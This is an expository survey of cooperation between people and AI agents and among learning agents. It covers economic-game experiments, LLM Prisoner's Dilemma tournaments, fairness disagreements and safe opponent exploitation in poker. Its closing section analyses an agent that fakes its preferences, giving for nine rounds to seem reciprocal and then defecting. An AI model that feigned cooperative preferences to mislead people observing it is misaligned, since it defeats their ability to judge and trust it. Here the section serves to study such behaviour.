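Distrust doesn't explain why people cooperated less with AI agents than with humans. In the Trust game, 83% of second players expected an AI agent to cooperate, and 79% expected a human to. Wanting to beat the machine wasn't the main reason either. In Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperator would have put people ahead of their partner but cost them 50 points, and cooperation rates there (86% with humans, 80% with AI agents) did not differ significantly. People who exploited a kind partner in Reciprocity also felt less guilty if the partner was an AI agent.

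An AI agent that learned about people by watching them play each other would greatly overestimate how often they reciprocate its trust. Trusting earns the first player more on average than ending the game if the second player reciprocates more than 30/70, or 43%, of the time. The agent would expect about 53 points for trusting, based on the human games, but it would get about 24, less than the 30 it would get by ending the game.

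In four replications, Karpus and colleagues described the AI agent differently, in some cases as earning money for an institution. People still exploited it in the Trust game, but the effect was weaker in Chicken. Participants in both the original experiments and the replications were in the United States. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). In the Trust game, second players cooperated with AI agents 56% of the time and with humans 66% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rates were 42% with AI agents and 41% with humans.

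Neither difference was significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a moderate gap in the Trust game. At 56%, trusting people would earn an AI agent about 39 points, so trusting them would gain points in Japan and lose points in the United States. Japanese participants who exploited an AI agent also reported more guilt than Americans who did so (2.5 versus 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6).

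The machines in the experiments above couldn't retaliate, but GPT-5.2 could in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026). People played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against the OpenAI model, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. The model nearly always cooperated first and then played much like tit-for-tat. With the payoffs used, always defecting against tit-for-tat would earn an average of 105 points per game, while cooperating would earn 150.

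Even so, people cooperated in only 49% of rounds when they couldn't communicate with the model, and Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 40% of them were playing always-defect. When people could chat with the model once before each game, they cooperated in 84% of rounds and almost nobody played always-defect. Part of this difference could be due to differences between the participants, because the two groups played in different laboratories.

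When players could chat before every round, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 about 8 percentage points more often than with other people, a difference of borderline significance. The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether people exploit a machine more than a person when they can't chat.

### How long do language models keep cooperating with defectors?

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Most were between two language models and ten fixed strategies, starting with two copies of each player. After each of the first four phases, players with higher average scores gained copies and those with low scores could die out. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 5.

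The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at three probabilities of a match ending after each round. The third column shows how often each model cooperated immediately after cooperating with a defector.

| | Cooperation overall | Cooperation after the opponent exploited it | Copies at the end, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini, 10% chance of ending** | 87.6% | 15.5% | 3 |
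| **Gemini, 10%** | 85.2% | 3.4% | 2 |
| **GPT-4o mini, 25%** | 87.1% | 18.5% | 2 |
| **Gemini, 25%** | 76.8% | 1.7% | 2 |
| **GPT-4o mini, 75%** | 95.7% | 16.7% | 0 |
| **Gemini, 75%** | 2.2% | 0% | 16 |

When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase. Even an agent that knew its opponent was playing tit-for-tat would have earned more on average by always defecting (5.3) than by cooperating (4), so misjudging opponents doesn't fully explain GPT-4o mini's failure. It also retaliated in about five of the six cases where it got the chance. But the average match lasted only 1.3 rounds, and conditional cooperation doesn't protect an agent from an opponent it won't meet again.

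Gemini won, but its payoffs were low by the end. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection, so nearly every encounter in the last phase was mutual defection, with a payoff of 1.

In longer matches, forgiveness was not clearly a disadvantage. In a tournament that added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Claude cooperated 62.6% of the time after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o mini and 9.1% for Gemini. Each model started with four copies. Claude ended with five, GPT-4o mini with three and Gemini with six. All three cooperated more than 92% of the time overall, so they had few defections to forgive. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences in the final counts may be due to chance.

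The models have changed a great deal since then. In Affonso's 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative of 25 models, but it rarely cooperated after an opponent had defected. Claude 3 Haiku had earlier cooperated 39.7% of the time even after mutual defection. The games and model sizes differ, but a model can evidently be very cooperative without being easy to exploit for long. OpenAI's models no longer stand out as trusting, and even GPT-5.4 cooperated only 48.4% of the time.

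*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) describes five-round games in which some of the agents persistently defected. Their presence lowered the cooperation rate from 95.4% to 83.0% when the agents ran on GPT-5.5, and from 77.9% to 65.4% when they ran on GLM-4.7. The lower rates include the defectors' own moves, so they don't show how much the other agents changed their behaviour.

Some language models cooperate even when no partner can reward them for it. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told models that their partner would change from round to round. People in the same situation cooperate about 28.5% of the time, but several open-source models cooperated more than 80% of the time. An agent that used one of these models to predict people would expect far too much cooperation.

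### What does conditional cooperation cost?

A conditional cooperator always loses something to a defector before it reacts, but it can lose more by mistaking a cooperative partner for a defector. In the earlier example, always defecting against tit-for-tat reduced the agent's payoff by 17.

The small language model that Das and Dube studied often made this mistake against tit-for-tat. In 94.6% of the rounds in which its reasoning ended with the wrong type, it had identified tit-for-tat as the most likely type earlier in the same reasoning. It also expressed less doubt as the games went on, whether or not it was right.

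Accidental defections cause false alarms too. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In simulated populations of 12 agents, those with higher payoffs tended to replace the others until only one attitude was left.

When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, the aggressive ones would have taken over in 67% of runs by chance alone. They did so in 12% to 65% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt, so cooperative and neutral strategies had an advantage. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, the aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs, so these mistakes removed most of that advantage.

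### When the help isn't what the other agent wants

Conditional cooperation doesn't help an agent that has misread its partner's preferences, because the partner may already be cooperating. Suppose blue reaches a patch with one apple and one pear before red does, and can take only one fruit. Blue likes apples best and believes red does too, but red prefers pears. If blue gives red's reward a weight above 1, it takes the pear and leaves the apple, and both agents earn 0.5. A selfish blue would have taken the apple, and both would have earned 1.

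In this case a higher weight on red's reward makes blue's mistake more harmful. With a weight below 1, blue would have taken the apple despite its wrong belief. The same happened in the Overcooked tests, where a partner that had inferred the chef's reward badly sometimes did more harm as it gave that reward more weight.

Red may also misread blue. A hostile blue would also take the pear, so red has little reason to see the choice as a failed attempt to cooperate. If red judges blue by the rewards red receives, it may start to retaliate, and blue may then infer that red was never cooperative.

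Blue could ask red what it wants. Suppose blue can bring red one fruit that red couldn't otherwise reach, and is 80% sure that red prefers apples. The right fruit gives red a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0.5. Bringing an apple gives red 0.9 on average, and asking first would raise this to 1, so asking is worthwhile if the total reward lost by asking is less than 0.1. If the wrong fruit made red ill, for a reward of −1, asking would be worth up to 0.4. In general, the answer is worth the probability of a mistake times the reward lost by making it.

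Asking takes time, requires a way to communicate, and only helps if the answer is honest. Red may have a reason to exaggerate how much it wants something, even if it has no reason to lie about which fruit it prefers.

Blue doesn't need to know which fruit red prefers if it lets red choose first. As long as each takes one fruit, red gets the one it wants, whatever blue believes. When red prefers pears, blue loses only the time it spends waiting. When red prefers apples, blue gives up 0.5 and red gains 0.5. Letting red choose first protects red from unwanted help, but it also makes blue easier to exploit, because blue may end up with nothing if red can take both fruits.

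### When the agents disagree about what is fair

Two agents can know each other's preferences, both want to cooperate, and still fail. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players each choose a concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

| | Other chooses Bach | Other chooses Stravinsky |
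|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the row player thinks the fair outcome is the one with the highest total payoff, it chooses Bach. If the column player thinks it is the one that gives the most to whoever gets less, it chooses Stravinsky, and both get 0 every round. The players don't have to be selfish to fail this way. If they swap principles, each chooses the concert that the other prefers, and both still get 0.

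Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It can arise when the payoffs are asymmetric, because reasonable principles can then select different outcomes. It doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious fair outcome. It also needn't arise when the payoffs for the two concerts are 3, 2 and 2, 3, because the players can toss a coin that both can see, and every principle that treats the players alike selects this solution.

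Stastny and colleagues tested learning agents by training them separately and then pairing them. Some used a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching agent that can pursue different ideas of fairness. Others used learning with opponent-learning awareness, in which each agent considers how its actions affect what the other learns. The separately trained agents typically cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins. In the asymmetric concert game and an asymmetric version of Coins, pairs with the same idea of fairness did slightly worse than agents trained together, while pairs with different ideas did much worse.

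The switching agent's protection against exploitation sometimes made matters worse. In the asymmetric version of Coins, the outcome with the highest total favours one player, so an agent that cares about equality may let the other take some extra coins as compensation. The switching agent treated some of these moves as defection and punished its partner, which started a conflict between two agents that were both trying to be fair.

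Language models agree easily when they share a standard of fairness. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, gave pairs of models up to five rounds to divide $10 and told each model to be greedy, fair or selfless. Two fair models always agreed, nearly always on the first offer. Every other combination needed several rounds on average, even two selfless models. The experiment didn't test rival ideas of fairness, though, because "fair" meant an even split for both players.

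Stastny and colleagues address this problem with an agent that accepts several ideas of fairness. The agent picks one to follow, and if its partner seems to be following a different one from its list, it picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that no idea on its list can explain. In their tests, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common.

However, a flexible agent invites its partner to be stubborn. Suppose that in the concert game, flexible players choose at random until they match and then stay with that concert, while stubborn ones insist on their favourite. With γ = 0.9, their expected returns are as follows:

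| | Column player flexible | Column player stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player flexible** | 27.3, 13.6 | 18.2, 18.2 |
| **Row player stubborn** | 36.4, 9.1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. Each player does better by being stubborn if the other is flexible, but if both are stubborn they get nothing. Stastny and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off, which flexibility can't remove, between avoiding conflict and avoiding exploitation.

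The agents' designers can avoid the conflict by agreeing on a bargaining rule before play begins. In the concert game, the usual rules give different outcomes, and some of these outcomes depend on the scale of the rewards. The last column shows the outcome each rule would give if the column player's rewards were ten times as large.

| Rule | What it maximises | Recommendation | With the column player's rewards × 10 |
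|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | The sum of the payoffs | Bach | Stravinsky |
| **Egalitarian** | The lower payoff | Stravinsky | Bach |
| **Nash** | The product of the payoffs | Toss a coin | Toss a coin |

An agent can't infer the scale of another's rewards from its choices, so two agents that agree on the utilitarian or egalitarian rule may still disagree about which outcome it selects. The Nash rule avoids this problem, though the agents still need to know what each would get if they failed to agree, which is 0 here. They also give up some total reward and some equality. The coin toss gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, a total of 4.5, while the utilitarian rule gives a total of 5 and the egalitarian rule gives 2 each.

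## What happens when an agent exploits on a mistaken model, and can the loss be limited?

To exploit an opponent, an agent has to depart from safe play, which gives the opponent a chance to exploit the agent. If the agent's model of the opponent is wrong, the agent may take this risk and gain nothing. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in two-player zero-sum games such as poker, where they can calculate how much an agent risks and limit it.

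### Why a best response is fragile

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. An agent that plays each move with probability 1/3 averages 0 whatever the opponent does. This is the equilibrium policy, and 0 is the value of the game, the highest average the agent can guarantee itself.

Suppose the agent estimates that its opponent plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. The best response is to play paper every time, which earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. But if the opponent switches to scissors, the agent loses 1 per round.

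The exploitability of a policy is the gap between the value of the game and the policy's payoff against the worst possible opponent:

exploitability = value of the game − lowest expected payoff against any opponent

The equilibrium policy has an exploitability of 0, and always playing paper has an exploitability of 1.

A best response can be just as exploitable when there is less to gain. If the opponent played rock 36% of the time and the other moves 32% each, always playing paper would still be the best response. The agent would gain an average of only 0.04 per round, but its exploitability would still be 1.

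*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that a slightly wrong model reduces the agent's payoff only slightly. If the opponent really plays rock 48% of the time and the other moves 26% each, always playing paper earns 0.22 instead of the predicted 0.25. Large losses come from large errors, for example when the opponent changes its policy or the model covers situations the agent has never observed.

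Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured these losses in two-player limit Texas hold'em. For each of seven poker programs, they typically watched five million hands, counted the program's actions in a simplified version of the game, and computed a best response to the resulting model. They then played each best response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program.

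Each best response beat its own target, but most lost to the other programs. All six best responses to other programs lost even to A60, a program so weak that the near-equilibrium program beat it easily.

### Trusting the model only part of the time

Johanson and colleagues proposed the restricted Nash response as a remedy. The agent assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise does whatever is best for itself, which in a zero-sum game is also worst for the agent. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the calculation as solving a larger game that starts with a random draw. The draw decides whether the opponent must follow the model, and only the opponent sees the result.

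When *p* = 0, the agent plays an equilibrium policy, and when *p* = 1, it plays the full best response. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it stays at the equilibrium until *p* reaches 67%. Between 67% and 89%, it plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. Above 89%, it always plays paper.

| | Rock, paper, scissors | Payoff if the model is right | Payoff in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
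| **Equilibrium** | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Best response in a third of rounds, equilibrium in the rest** | 2/9, 5/9, 2/9 | 0.083 | −0.333 |
| **Restricted Nash response, *p* = 0.75** | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| **Best response** | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

The restricted response gains two thirds as much as the best response and is a third as exploitable. Alternating between the equilibrium and the best response carries the same risk as the restricted response but gains only half as much. It sometimes plays scissors, which lose to the opponent's favourite move, and it plays rock less often, which leaves the agent less protected against scissors.

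Johanson and colleagues prove that no other policy that is equally or less exploitable can earn more against the model. In the poker tests, they chose *p* so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a bet per hand. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750. The table shows winnings in the same unit for three of the seven targets.

| | A60 | PsOpti4 | S1399 |
|---|---|---|---|
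| **Best response against its target** | 2,170 | 137 | 118 |
| **Best response, average against all eight programs** | −142 | −129 | −11 |
| **Restricted response against its target** | 582 | 85 | 112 |
| **Restricted response, average against all eight** | 78 | 43 | 58 |
| **Near-equilibrium program against the target** | 93 | 36 | 68 |

The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 against the same eight opponents, so a restricted response to one program was not much better overall. But it earned more against its target without losing heavily to the others.

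Restricted responses were also less sensitive to small changes in the opponent. S1239 and S1399 are nearly the same program, yet the best response to S1399 won only 75 against S1239, about 30% less than the 106 won by the response designed for S1239. The corresponding restricted responses won 105 and 111.

In another test, an agent chose among four prepared responses according to how well each was doing. When the responses were restricted, the agent earned more than the near-equilibrium program, even against two programs that Johanson and colleagues had not used to prepare the responses. With full best responses, it did poorly against those two.

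### Using the amount of data to set the trust

A single value of *p* applies to the whole game, but an agent's knowledge of its opponent is uneven. In poker, the agent sees how the opponent opens in every hand but may never see how the opponent reacts to a third raise on the last card. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) shows how badly the restricted Nash response can do when the model has gaps.

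Where Johanson and Bowling had no observations, their model assumed that the opponent would call, or match the bet. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising *p* made the response more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent. Even a million games of the opponent playing against a copy of itself did not help, because the opponent avoided many situations in these games and the model relied on this assumption there. Johanson and Bowling got good results only by watching the opponent play a program that never folds, which forced the opponent into more of these situations.

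Their alternative, the data-biased response, sets a separate *p* for each decision the opponent might face. One of their rules is

*p* = *p*_max × *n* / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is how often the agent has seen the opponent make that decision. With *p*_max = 1, a single observation gives *p* = 0.5 and nine give *p* = 0.9. With no observations, *p* is 0, so the agent prepares for the worst instead of relying on a guess.

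Johanson and Bowling tested several such rules on a program that plays a little too aggressively. A rule that applied *p*_max after a single observation led the agent to exploit weaknesses that existed only in the model, while rules that required more evidence avoided this. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, the responses gained little, but they were only marginally more exploitable as long as *p*_max was below 1. Records of the opponent playing itself also became useful, though less so than games against the program that never folds.

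Johanson and Bowling also give a Bayesian reason for the rule. Suppose the agent can't settle on one prior belief about the opponent but is sure that the right one carries no more weight than a single observation. The rule then gives the agent the policy that does best under the least favourable of these priors.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

With both methods, the designer chooses how much to trust the model and then finds out how exploitable the result is. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, start with the limit instead. They call a policy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. The agent picks the ε-safe policy that earns most against its model and updates ε after every round:

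new ε = old ε + allowance + expected payoff against the opponent's action − value of the game

The allowed loss shrinks over time, for example as 1/*t* in round *t*. It totals about 5.2 over 100 rounds and 9.8 over 10,000, which averages 0.052 per round in the shorter match and 0.001 in the longer one. The agent can start exploiting at once, but it keeps the full value of the game only in the long run.

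Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, show that an agent can exploit an opponent without putting the value of the game at risk, disproving their own earlier conjecture. Their agent starts with a budget of zero and plays an equilibrium policy. Whenever the opponent makes a mistake that gives this policy more than the value of the game, the agent adds the difference to its budget. It can then play a policy whose exploitability is no larger than the budget.

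Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors sometimes runs out of time and forfeits the round, which gives the agent a payoff of 1. After one forfeit, the budget is 1, enough for the agent to play paper with certainty in the next round. If the opponent plays rock, the budget rises to 2. If the opponent plays scissors, the budget falls to 0 and the agent returns to the equilibrium. In expectation, the agent can lose no more than the opponent has given it.

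The budget counts expected payoffs, so luck doesn't affect it. If an agent following the equilibrium policy happens to play rock against scissors, it wins the round but adds nothing to its budget, because the policy averages 0 against scissors.

This makes the method very cautious. Without forfeits, the budget in rock-paper-scissors would stay at zero even if the opponent played rock every time. The equilibrium policy earns the same against every move, so it gains nothing extra from the opponent's bias. McCracken and Bowling's agent has an allowance, so it could exploit this opponent.

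Ganzfried and Sandholm's methods also require an exact equilibrium policy, which nobody can compute for the largest forms of poker. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) replaces the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting policy. If that policy could lose 0.05 per round, the agent counts anything better than −0.05 as a gift and guarantees itself only −0.05. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also argues that the traditional standard is too strict when even policies that don't try to exploit anyone are exploitable.

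### Checking each policy before playing it

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) combines restricted responses with a fixed limit on exploitability. Its method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses, addresses opponents that deviate slightly from equilibrium in many situations instead of making one obvious mistake. An agent may spend the whole match waiting for proof of a profitable weakness, but it may lose heavily if it plays a full best response based on early evidence.

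The main test game is Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker with six cards and 288 decision points. The agent goes through three steps at set times during a match.

1. **Detection.** The agent groups similar situations into 12 pools, for example all those where the opponent holds a pair and faces a raise. For each pool, it compares how often the opponent folds, calls or raises with the equilibrium frequencies. It uses confidence sequences, which are confidence intervals that remain valid however often the agent checks them. The agent records a deviation only if the whole interval is more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. Under the method's statistical assumptions, the chance of even one false alarm in the match is at most 5%.

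2. **A conservative model.** The agent assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows. Suppose the equilibrium frequency of folding is 0.30 and the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.75. The agent then adds 0.15 to the probability of folding at each decision in the pool, although its best estimate of the difference is 0.30. Wherever it has found no deviation, it assumes equilibrium play.

3. **Response and check.** The agent computes restricted responses to this model at several values of *p*, using the form that mixes the model with free play at each decision. Before it plays a response, it calculates the exact exploitability by finding the best possible reply to it. If the result is above a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the agent rejects the response and tries a smaller *p* or keeps one that has passed.

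The exploitability calculation doesn't use the model, so the limit holds even if the model is wrong. Even an opponent that knows the agent's policy can win, on average, at most 0.15 chips per hand more than the value of the game, apart from a small numerical error.

*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an agent that keeps a set of policies likely to include the opponent's true one. With high probability, the agent's payoff stays above the guaranteed minimum, but it can fall below that if the set leaves out the true policy.

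Contrary to what Li and Huang write, some earlier guarantees don't weaken when the opponent model is wrong. Jeary and Turrini's algorithm, for example, also calculates the exploitability of a best response before playing it, and plays it only if the budget is large enough. Li and Huang's agent has a fixed budget from the start, so it doesn't have to wait for gifts, but its guarantee is weaker. Over 800 hands, the budget allows an expected loss of up to 120 chips, whereas Ganzfried and Sandholm's agent risks none of the value of the game.

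Li and Huang first gave the agent an exact model of each opponent to see how much a restricted response can gain for a given risk. Against one opponent that called far too often, a response with *p* = 0.5 achieved 46% of the best response's gain and was only 6% as exploitable. Against the opponent closest to equilibrium, the agent could gain almost nothing within the budget, and the full best response was the most exploitable policy in the comparison.

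In the main experiment, the agent learned about each opponent over 800 hands. Twelve opponents made one or two isolated blunders, and twelve deviated slightly everywhere. The all-or-nothing rule in the table plays the equilibrium, tests a suspected weakness in 10% of hands, and switches to a full best response once its winnings show that this is profitable. The random mixture plays a full best response to the conservative model half the time and the equilibrium otherwise. Gains are in chips per hand over the last fifth of the match.

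| | Average gain | Opponents exploited, out of 24 | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best response with perfect knowledge** | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| **All-or-nothing rule** | 0.034 | 11 | Not checked |
| **Random mixture** | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| **Restricted response, *p* fixed at 0.5** | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| **Li and Huang's method** | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

Li and Huang's method gained 6.2 times as much as the all-or-nothing rule and stayed within its budget. It gained about 18% of what an agent with perfect knowledge could have. The random mixture gained slightly more than Li and Huang's method but exceeded the budget by a factor of nearly 14.

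The restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 did almost as well as the full method, so adjusting *p* during the match added little to the average gain. The check still mattered because nobody could have known beforehand that 0.5 was safe. In a smaller test, *p* = 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248, well over the budget.

The average also combines very different results for the two groups of opponents. With *p* fixed at 0.5, the agent gained 0.370 per hand against those that blundered and only 0.017 against those that deviated slightly everywhere. The full method acted against just two opponents in the second group, although it was meant for that group.

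The difficulty is that the agent gets too little data. It needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, and 800 hands supply only 40 to 155 per pool. In a separate test with longer matches, the agent acted against one of the 12 opponents at 800 hands, five at 2,400 and seven at 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.30 chips per hand to a perfectly informed agent, but Li and Huang's agent gained nothing from them in 800 hands because the relevant situation was too rare.

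They also tested the limit in 36,000 hands of Leduc, a larger version of Leduc, and the bluffing game Liar's Dice, against opponents that changed their play, including one that computed a best reply to every new policy and one that first showed a false weakness. The agent's expected loss never exceeded the calculated limit by more than the numerical tolerance of 0.005 chips. Since the calculation covers every possible opponent, this mainly confirms that the software works. The comparison with an agent that had no budget is more informative. Against the opponent that always found the best reply, that agent lost 1.79 chips per hand in Leduc, while the budgeted agent's expected loss never exceeded 0.063.

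The check takes about three milliseconds in Leduc, while computing a response takes 6.6 seconds. But the check goes through the entire game, and even limit hold'em has about 10¹⁸ states. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* describes a method for larger games that recomputes the policy during play and still has an upper bound on exploitability.

Other agents learn to exploit from experience and have no such bound. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker agent that made large gains against flawed, hand-written opponents and remained competitive against equilibrium policies. That result doesn't show that the agent is hard to exploit, because even an easily exploited agent can break even against an equilibrium policy, as one that always plays paper does in rock-paper-scissors.

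### What changes when there is cooperation to lose

All these guarantees apply to two-player zero-sum games, where the agent has no cooperation to lose. In a general-sum game, a mistaken attempt to exploit can also end cooperation or provoke retaliation. The value of the game also no longer provides an agreed safe minimum.

The closest substitute is the safety value, the highest payoff that a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is 1, which a player guarantees by defecting. By this standard, always defecting has no risk and would pass Li and Huang's check even with a budget of zero. But in the repeated game with γ = 0.9, an agent that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 17 less than it would by cooperating. The check measures how low the agent's payoff could fall, but not how much it loses when the opponent stops cooperating.

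The safety value is even less useful if the opponent can hurt the agent whatever the agent does. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, point out that every policy may then be equally safe. In Apple-Pear, suppose red could trample the whole patch and leave both agents with nothing. Blue's worst case would be 0 whether it took only apples or everything, so a safety limit would never stop it from exploiting red, even though taking everything might make red trample the patch.

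In a zero-sum game, the opponent that does best for itself also does the most harm to the agent. In a general-sum game, these can be different opponents, so researchers have to decide which one to guard against. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) studied how to exploit noisily rational opponents. It used the usual measure of exploitability in zero-sum games, but in general-sum games it measured the agent's payoff against a rational, selfish opponent. The general-sum measure shows whether the agent can cope with a smarter opponent, but not with one that aims to harm it.

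Damer and Gini guard against both. Their agent assumes that the opponent follows the prediction with some probability and otherwise plays the best response to the agent's policy. It also limits how far its payoff can fall below the safety value. They tested this in a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors in which some pairs of moves give both players a bonus and others a penalty. In equilibrium, each player averages 0.

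When the agent predicted rock with a probability below 0.6, it mixed two moves and earned 0.7, whether the opponent played rock or a best response. Above 0.6, it played a single move, which earned 1.5 if the prediction was right and −0.5 against a best response.

The restricted Nash response did worse when Damer and Gini applied it to general-sum games. In their version of the Traveler's Dilemma, two players who both name 10 get 10 each, but the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest number, 1. Against an opponent that always played a best response, the agent using the restricted Nash response quickly settled on 1. Damer and Gini's agent did better because it considered how the opponent would respond to its policy. But it chose a policy for one round at a time, so it didn't plan for later retaliation. They acknowledge that their agent would fall back to the safety value against a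 mildly hostile opponent, even though giving that opponent a better reason to cooperate might earn more.

### Safe Equilibrium

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) extends the idea behind restricted responses to general-sum games and games with more than two players. The agent assumes that the opponent is rational with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε tries to minimise the agent's payoff. In a safe equilibrium, the agent's policy is a best response to this mixture. Ganzfried proves that every game with a finite number of players and actions has a safe equilibrium, and that finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

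His first example is Chicken, in which two drivers approach a one-lane bridge. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the one who goes straight gets 1 and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if both go straight, each gets −10. Going straight is worthwhile only if the other driver goes straight less than 10% of the time. A hostile driver always goes straight, so once ε is above 10%, the agent should always swerve.

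Below 10%, safe equilibrium allows more than one policy. Ganzfried shows that swerving 90% of the time, which is also the policy in one of the game's Nash equilibria, qualifies. Always swerving and always going straight also qualify, each with a different response from the rational opponent, so the agent still has to guess which equilibrium the opponent expects.

In another example, a guard chooses which of three targets to defend. For values of ε between about 0.31 and 0.57, the safe equilibrium policy lies between the Nash equilibrium and the most cautious policy. If the agent has a model of the opponent, Ganzfried suggests replacing the hostile policy with that model, which turns the safe equilibrium into a general-sum version of the restricted Nash response.

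Whether a safe equilibrium protects cooperation depends on whether the players choose an action for one round or a policy for the whole repeated game. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent defects at every value of ε, because defecting always earns more. The result can change if each player chooses either tit-for-tat or permanent defection for the whole repeated game, with γ = 0.9. A hostile opponent defects permanently, and a rational one does best against tit-for-tat by also playing tit-for-tat. Against an opponent playing tit-for-tat, the agent earns 30 with tit-for-tat and 13 with permanent defection. Against a permanent defector, it earns 9 and 10 respectively. Tit-for-tat is therefore its best response unless the opponent is hostile with a probability above 94%. Permanent defection by both players is also a safe equilibrium, so cooperation is possible in the repeated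 game but not guaranteed.

### Greedy when sure, conservative when uncertain

An agent can also decide during play whether its model is good enough to use. In *Greedy When Sure and Conservative When Uncertain About the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022), the agent learns compact descriptions of many possible opponent policies and a single response policy that takes a description as input. During play, it uses Bayesian inference to estimate which description fits the current opponent, then chooses between the response to this estimate and a fixed conservative policy. This gives a better regret bound than always using either one.

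A regret bound offers less protection against an opponent that retaliates. Such bounds usually compare the agent's rewards with what another policy would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. Once tit-for-tat starts retaliating, defecting is the best reply to its moves, so the comparison doesn't count the cooperation the agent has already lost.

The agent also needs a suitable conservative policy. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is the natural choice. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.9, the highest return the agent can guarantee itself is 10, by always defecting. Tit-for-tat guarantees only 9 but earns 30 with a partner that reciprocates. An agent willing to risk losing 1 unit of return over the whole game could therefore use tit-for-tat as its conservative policy.

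## What if the other agent hides or fakes its preferences?

An agent that knows others are inferring its preferences from its actions has a reason to choose those actions partly to influence what others infer. The ambiguities described earlier arise by accident, but an agent can also create them on purpose or lead an observer to a false conclusion.

Suppose two agents meet for ten rounds. In each round, both decide at the same time whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 3. One is a reciprocator that gives in the first round and then keeps giving as long as the other gave in the round before.

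| The other agent | Its total | The reciprocator's total |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish, never gives** | 3 | −1 |
| **Selfish, gives for nine rounds and then stops** | 21 | 17 |
| **Always gives** | 20 | 20 |

The selfish agent gives up 1 per round to keep receiving 3, and stops only when the reciprocator can no longer respond. It earns 18 more this way than it would by never giving. The reciprocator also does better than it would against an openly selfish agent.

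A selfish agent (*w* = 0) that plans ahead makes the same nine gifts as an agent with *w* = 1, so the gifts don't distinguish the two. An observer that treated each gift as sincere, as in the earlier example with λ = 1, would still conclude that *w* = 1 was about 43,000 times as likely as *w* = 0.

### Pretending to reciprocate

This pretence works only if the reciprocator doesn't expect the final refusal. If it did, it would refuse in round ten as well. The selfish agent would then have no reason to give in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two players who know that they are both selfish and rational, and know which round is last, should never give.

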